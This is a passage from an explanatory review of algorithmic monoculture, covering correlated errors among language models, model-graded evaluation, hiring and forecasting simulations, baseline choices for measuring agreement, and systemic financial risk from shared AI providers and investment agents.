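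More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. If that trend has continued, a market with several highly accurate models could offer less variety than buyers would expect from the number of suppliers. Some pairs of models made almost identical errors for no known reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

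Shared errors distort the common practice of using one AI model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model gave others credit for sharing its mistakes. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect.

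Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, each firm interviewed its top-rated quarter of the applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 percent got none. If they had all used one model, 75 percent would have got none, since every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Some of the people left out may have been unsuitable for the job.

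In a simulated market with 30 jobs and 60 applicants, the results matched Peng and Garg's theoretical predictions. Firms that all used one model were the least likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Applicants who got jobs, however, were more likely to get one they wanted. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

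The firms did best with the latest models from five different companies. These models resembled each other more than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The human scores covered only 30 résumés and 15 jobs, so the result is modest evidence about real hiring.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) found less exclusion. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person. Rewording the prompt produced some variety even from a single model. The high exclusion in Kim and colleagues' simulation depends partly on its strict cutoff, under which each firm rejected three-quarters of applicants.

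### Forecasting errors, and whether people absorb them

Shared errors also matter in forecasting, because averaging several forecasts does not remove them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The figure barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

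A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For n equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Similarly, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents built on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, the agents were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one agent alone.

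But Spiro's correlation overstates how alike the models are. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster faces the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts produce related errors. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters ignore the questions and give random probabilities around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro notes that the correlation between human forecasters is typically only 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is informative only if both sets of figures measure error on similarly uncertain questions.

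Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards those of the models. They also moved towards what eventually happened, and Spiro found no clear influence from the models after accounting for this. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule one out. Metaculus users are also a demanding test case, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

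People may have influenced the models, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT's release, people on Metaculus already tended to overestimate the likelihood of the same kinds of events as the models did, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. This resemblance disappeared in later questions, but with only five categories of question to compare, the change could easily be due to chance.

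### How much agreement should independent models show?

All these studies compare observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent systems. The expected figure depends on assumptions, and a few very hard questions are enough to make a simple calculation misleading.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Ten are very hard, and each model gets them wrong 90 percent of the time. On the other 90, each model is wrong 10 percent of the time. Within each group, the models err independently.

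| | Questions | Expected errors per model | Expected errors shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Other | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 9.0 |

The two models have nothing in common except the questions, and each is wrong on 18 percent of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.2 percent of the questions (0.18 × 0.18), but both are wrong on 9 percent. With a third model of the same kind, all three would be wrong on 7.4 percent, more than twelve times the 0.6 percent expected if errors were independent.

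Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by considering only questions that both models got wrong, but tempting wrong answers can have a similar effect. If one of three wrong options attracts 70 percent of mistakes and the others 15 percent each, two independent models that both err will choose the same wrong option about 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if mistakes were spread evenly.

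Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that no measure of excess agreement can avoid such choices. Raghavan is an author of the 2021 theorem, and Nikhil Garg worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They returned to the same two leaderboards and first used baselines that treat all questions as equally difficult, including Kim and colleagues' own. These showed substantial excess agreement. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the question as well as on the model:

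P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + bᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Much of the excess agreement disappeared.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. Jo and colleagues prove this with a construction that gives each question a hidden type specifying exactly which models will get it right. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so there is no correlation left to explain. The baseline then fits any data perfectly, including data from copies of a single model.

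Estimates of difficulty have a related weakness because they come from the same models whose similarity is in question. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues applied their method to a group of very similar models, it classified questions as extremely easy or extremely hard, which hid the similarity. The method is therefore least reliable when monoculture is strongest. They recommend testing a varied set of models, choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, and checking whether the conclusion holds with a different baseline.

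Toups and colleagues had defended the simpler baseline by arguing that difficulty depends on who is attempting the task. For one set of face photographs, they could measure difficulty independently of the models, using labels from ten people per image. The three products failed together more often on images that people disagreed about, but also on some that nearly everyone labelled the same way, so difficulty for humans was only part of the explanation. Toups and colleagues also calculated that difficulty alone could account for their results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. Even if difficulty did explain the failures, the people whom every system fails would be no better off.

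The reason does matter for the component-sharing hypothesis, which is a claim about causes. This dispute is less of a problem for the 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, because hard cases should affect their shared-data and separate-data models alike.

Jo and colleagues found that the models on the HELM leaderboard differed mainly in overall ability, but the sample had too little variety to show whether they also shared particular weaknesses. The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard formed two distinct clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. The clusters corresponded to the models' contributors and families, and specialisation in different subjects did not explain them. Jo and colleagues concluded that there was some monoculture among the Hugging Face models, and that a baseline flexible enough to absorb the clusters would have hidden it.

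## Do a few shared models put whole sectors at risk?

Systemic risk is the risk that one fault or shock harms many organisations at once because they depend on the same thing. Sharing a system can create this risk without making any one organisation's failures more frequent. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that is down one day in a hundred. If they use ten separate systems with unrelated faults, a failure occurs somewhere on about one day in ten, usually at only one hospital, and the others can take its patients. If they share one system, all ten lose it at once on one day in a hundred. Each hospital loses the same number of days either way, but the shared system is worse because the hospitals can't cover for one another when it fails.

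### An argument older than the theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper cites earlier work on agriculture, computer security and credit scoring for the argument about shocks. Security researchers had extended the comparison with crop disease to computers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 paper by Daniel Geer and others for the point that one attack can bring down a network of machines running identical software. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued in 2014 that lenders' increasingly similar ways of assessing borrowers had failed together when the economy changed. In their example, the methods failed because they no longer fit the conditions, without any attack or broken machine.

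Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey also warned in 2020 that uniform deep-learning models could increase herding in finance, with investors buying and selling together (cited in Kohli, 2026, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*). Their argument does not depend on the theorem, which Kleinberg and Raghavan published later.

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), raised the same concern in a speech in autumn 2026. By then nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Lagarde said most uses still involved little autonomy, but that AI agents were starting to make more decisions on their own in areas such as trading strategy.

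### What must be shared for harm to spread

An outage at a provider affects every organisation that uses the same running service. A second vendor helps most if each organisation can switch to it. If five of the ten hospitals moved to an equally reliable rival system, all ten would fail together on one day in 10,000, but some hospitals would fail on about two days in a hundred. If every hospital kept the rival system ready as a backup, none would fail unless both systems did. Both calculations assume the two vendors' outages are unrelated. If the vendors rent computing power from the same cloud company, one fault there could disable both.

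Backups may also be hard to find. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that British financial leaders in the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed how scarce alternative models and computing power can be. Regulators already have some tools for dealing with outages. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets rules for how financial firms manage technology suppliers, and British regulators can directly oversee suppliers whose disruption could affect many financial institutions.

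A defect inherited from a foundation model can do harm even while every product built on it keeps running. The Stanford report compares such a defect to a faulty part used in many cars. Using several vendors gives no protection if they all build on the defective model, and perhaps little if their different models learned from the same data. Cohen and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by randomness in training from mistakes caused by the data. A second model trained on the same data may avoid a mistake of the first kind, but retraining can't supply information that the data lack.

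Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group of creditworthy borrowers, and all lenders train their models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen records. There is a 37 percent chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case every lender may reject the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 4,600 shared records, however many lenders there are.

A security flaw does wider harm when an attack that works against one deployment also works against others. An attacker can choose when to strike, so failures that would otherwise be scattered over time may happen at once. Using several vendors helps only if their models have different weaknesses, which buyers can't easily check. Many developers train models partly on the output of a few leading ones, a practice called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that groups of models were easier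 to compromise together after distillation. In a small controlled test, each model remained about as easy to attack as before, so a developer who tested the models one at a time would have missed the change.

Similar decisions made at the same time can do harm even if every system works as designed. Selling lowers prices, and lower prices can prompt more selling. This requires the sellers to share a rule or a reaction, but not a supplier. Kohli gives two examples that predate foundation models. In October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion under portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings sold at the same time.

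Incentives can also lead people to make the same decision, whatever software advises them. A depositor who expects others to empty a bank has a reason to withdraw first. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading language models in simulated bank runs, debt rollovers and crowdfunding campaigns, and found failures across the models. The most successful remedies secured commitments from enough participants before the problem became self-reinforcing.

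Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that the type of algorithm also affects the risk of runs. In their simulations, agents using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, coordinated closely but were prone to runs. Language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Replacing one vendor with several would therefore do little to reduce the risk if all the systems followed the same selling rule or faced the same reason to run, while changing the algorithm or the incentives might do more.

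### The assessments of November 2026

*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), an assessment the ECB published on 18 November 2026, examines how banks, asset managers and other companies use AI. Its main warning, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that reliance on a few providers of models and cloud services could amplify risks across the financial system, even when institutions use AI for different tasks.

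About 20 percent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than the year before. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, the share of task-oriented interactions that automated work rather than assisting the user rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August. An indicator built for recent research showed that a sizeable share of companies, mainly in information technology and finance, had some exposure to AI-related opportunities and risks.

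These figures measure adoption and exposure, but not how often a shared provider fails or how much damage a failure would cause. Inferring systemic risk from widespread use therefore requires judgement. EconoTimes reports that the recommendations include better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

The assessment appeared as a special feature in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In the foreword, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, also mentions heavy reliance on a few outside providers, but gives more space to the high share prices and growing debts of AI companies. Those are a separate danger, because a crash in AI shares would hurt many investors at once through the assets they have in common, whether or not they use the same models.

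On 23 November, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The university warned in its announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), that failures could spread across entire industries. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the researchers distinguish concentration risk, which comes from dependence on common providers, from correlation risk, which arises when different systems respond or fail in similar ways. An outage is an example of concentration risk, while correlation risk includes cases where two unconnected products make the same bad decision, which counting suppliers would not reveal.

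These conclusions rest on 50 interviews conducted between July and September 2026, 36 of them with executives at Zurich, so they largely reflect expert judgement within one company. The researchers did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. They sort risks into four zones by how easily a company can detect a fault and assign responsibility for it, and by how far the damage could spread. As Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes, this classification does not estimate how likely failures are.

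Insurers rely on their customers' losses being largely independent, but a weakness shared by many AI systems could produce claims from several industries at once. Such a weakness may become apparent only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies. The university recommends that companies trace what their suppliers depend on and test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to another system, or continue critical work without AI. Being able to continue without AI is the most general safeguard, because it works even if the alternative AI system has the same fault.

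### AI agents that manage household wealth

A simulation can isolate the effect of concentration, which surveys and interviews cannot, by changing the number of providers and holding everything else fixed. Kohli, an independent researcher, ran such a simulation in October 2026 for AI agents that manage people's investments. Each agent uses one of a few foundation models to form views about shares, then adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk and trades. The simulated market uses the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades raise or lower the resulting prices.

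In the baseline, agents manage 5 percent of the market. One provider serves 80.5 percent of clients, matching the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30 percent halve them after a loss of more than 15 percent. These risk checks run daily. Agents also become more active after large market moves because clients consult them more.

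The agents' views are far from independent. Kohli calculates the average correlation between two clients' views as

r = (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H],

where h is the share of variation in views that is personal to each client, ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models, and H measures concentration, from near 0 for many equal providers to 1 for a single provider. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, the correlation is about 0.49. For a very large number of clients, the formula for equivalent independent forecasters becomes 1/r, so millions of clients count as only about two independent decision-makers. Even unlimited equal providers would raise the number only to about 3.5, because the models would still agree with one another.

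This lack of independence did not make market-wide falls worse. Kohli measured the fall that agents' own trading caused in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. That fall grew from 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market to 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent, but did not grow with concentration. Agents' views mostly concern which shares to prefer, so agents that agree will buy one share and sell another, with little effect on the market as a whole. The market falls when the risk rules lead many agents to cut their holdings at once, whichever model they use. With the same views, these agents caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older type of automated adviser that reviews each client monthly.

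Concentration matters more when one provider's model goes wrong. Kohli gave agents false, pessimistic information for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05 percent when the information reached only the clients of a provider with 80 percent of the market, and by 0.19 percent when it reached only the clients of one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false information, prices fell by 1.2 to 1.3 percent whether or not one provider was dominant.

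The remedies that worked in the simulations changed how agents trade.

| Remedy | Change in the worst market falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| More personalised views | +3% to +6% |
| Large random variation added to views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on agents' trading once it exceeds 20% of daily volume | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
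| Spread trades, trading cap and different settings combined | −63% |

Giving agents different settings and also spreading out their trades had no measurable cost to clients. Different settings worked best for rules triggered by volatility, since all agents see the same volatile market. Spreading out trades worked best for rules triggered by losses, because large, sudden sales cause losses that trigger further sales.

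Kohli also concludes that more diverse models would reduce crowding into individual shares, but the simulations offer little support for this. Moving to ten equal providers changed the resulting price distortions by no more than about 5 percent, which is roughly the margin of error. More personalised views reduced the distortions between shares by 10 to 15 percent.

The result about concentration depends on the choice to write the risk rules as formulas, which work the same way whichever foundation model an agent uses. If real agents let the language model decide when to leave the market, a dominant model could cause many of them to sell at once. The experiment with false information supports this concern, since a pessimistic error at a dominant provider lowered the whole market.

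Kohli acknowledges that there is not yet large-scale data on how such agents trade, and that the simulation leaves out investors who might anticipate the agents' sales and trade against them. The effect also varies between crises. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, the fall was about 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, it was about 1.5 points shallower, because agents sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

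### What the 2021 theorem supports

Researchers who write about correlated failure often cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper. Kohli and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues both describe its theorem accurately, but they then turn to market crashes and security flaws, which the theorem does not cover. Cohen and colleagues cite the paper for a broader idea of monoculture, the tendency of models with shared components to fail on the same inputs. Kleinberg is one of those colleagues, so he evidently accepts the broader use of the word, although it describes a different problem from the one in the theorem.

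In the theorem, the loss comes from firms competing for the same candidates. If both firms in the worked example could hire the same person, the loss would disappear, because each firm's hire would be worth 7.33 on average with the shared algorithm, compared with 7.14 with a human evaluator.

The theorem can therefore apply to other rivals choosing from one pool, if its conditions on accuracy and errors hold. For example, investment funds may compete to buy the same start-up, or universities to hire the same professor. The theorem does not apply to hospitals that share a diagnostic system, because a correct diagnosis at one hospital takes nothing away from another. It also does not explain why an outage or a security flaw would spread.

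Investors who trade the same shares are a less clear case. They do compete, because each purchase can raise the price for the next buyer. But the theorem doesn't include prices, and the damage in a sell-off comes from how prices respond when many people sell. An argument about that damage needs a model of the market, like Kohli's, or evidence from past crashes.

A hospital that switches to the most reliable system on the market loses fewer days to failures, but if its neighbours already use that system, it can no longer take their patients when the system fails. Each hospital may gain from switching while the region becomes more fragile. The employers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 model face a similar dilemma, but whether the hospitals would end up worse off overall depends on how much harm a joint failure does, which the model does not measure.
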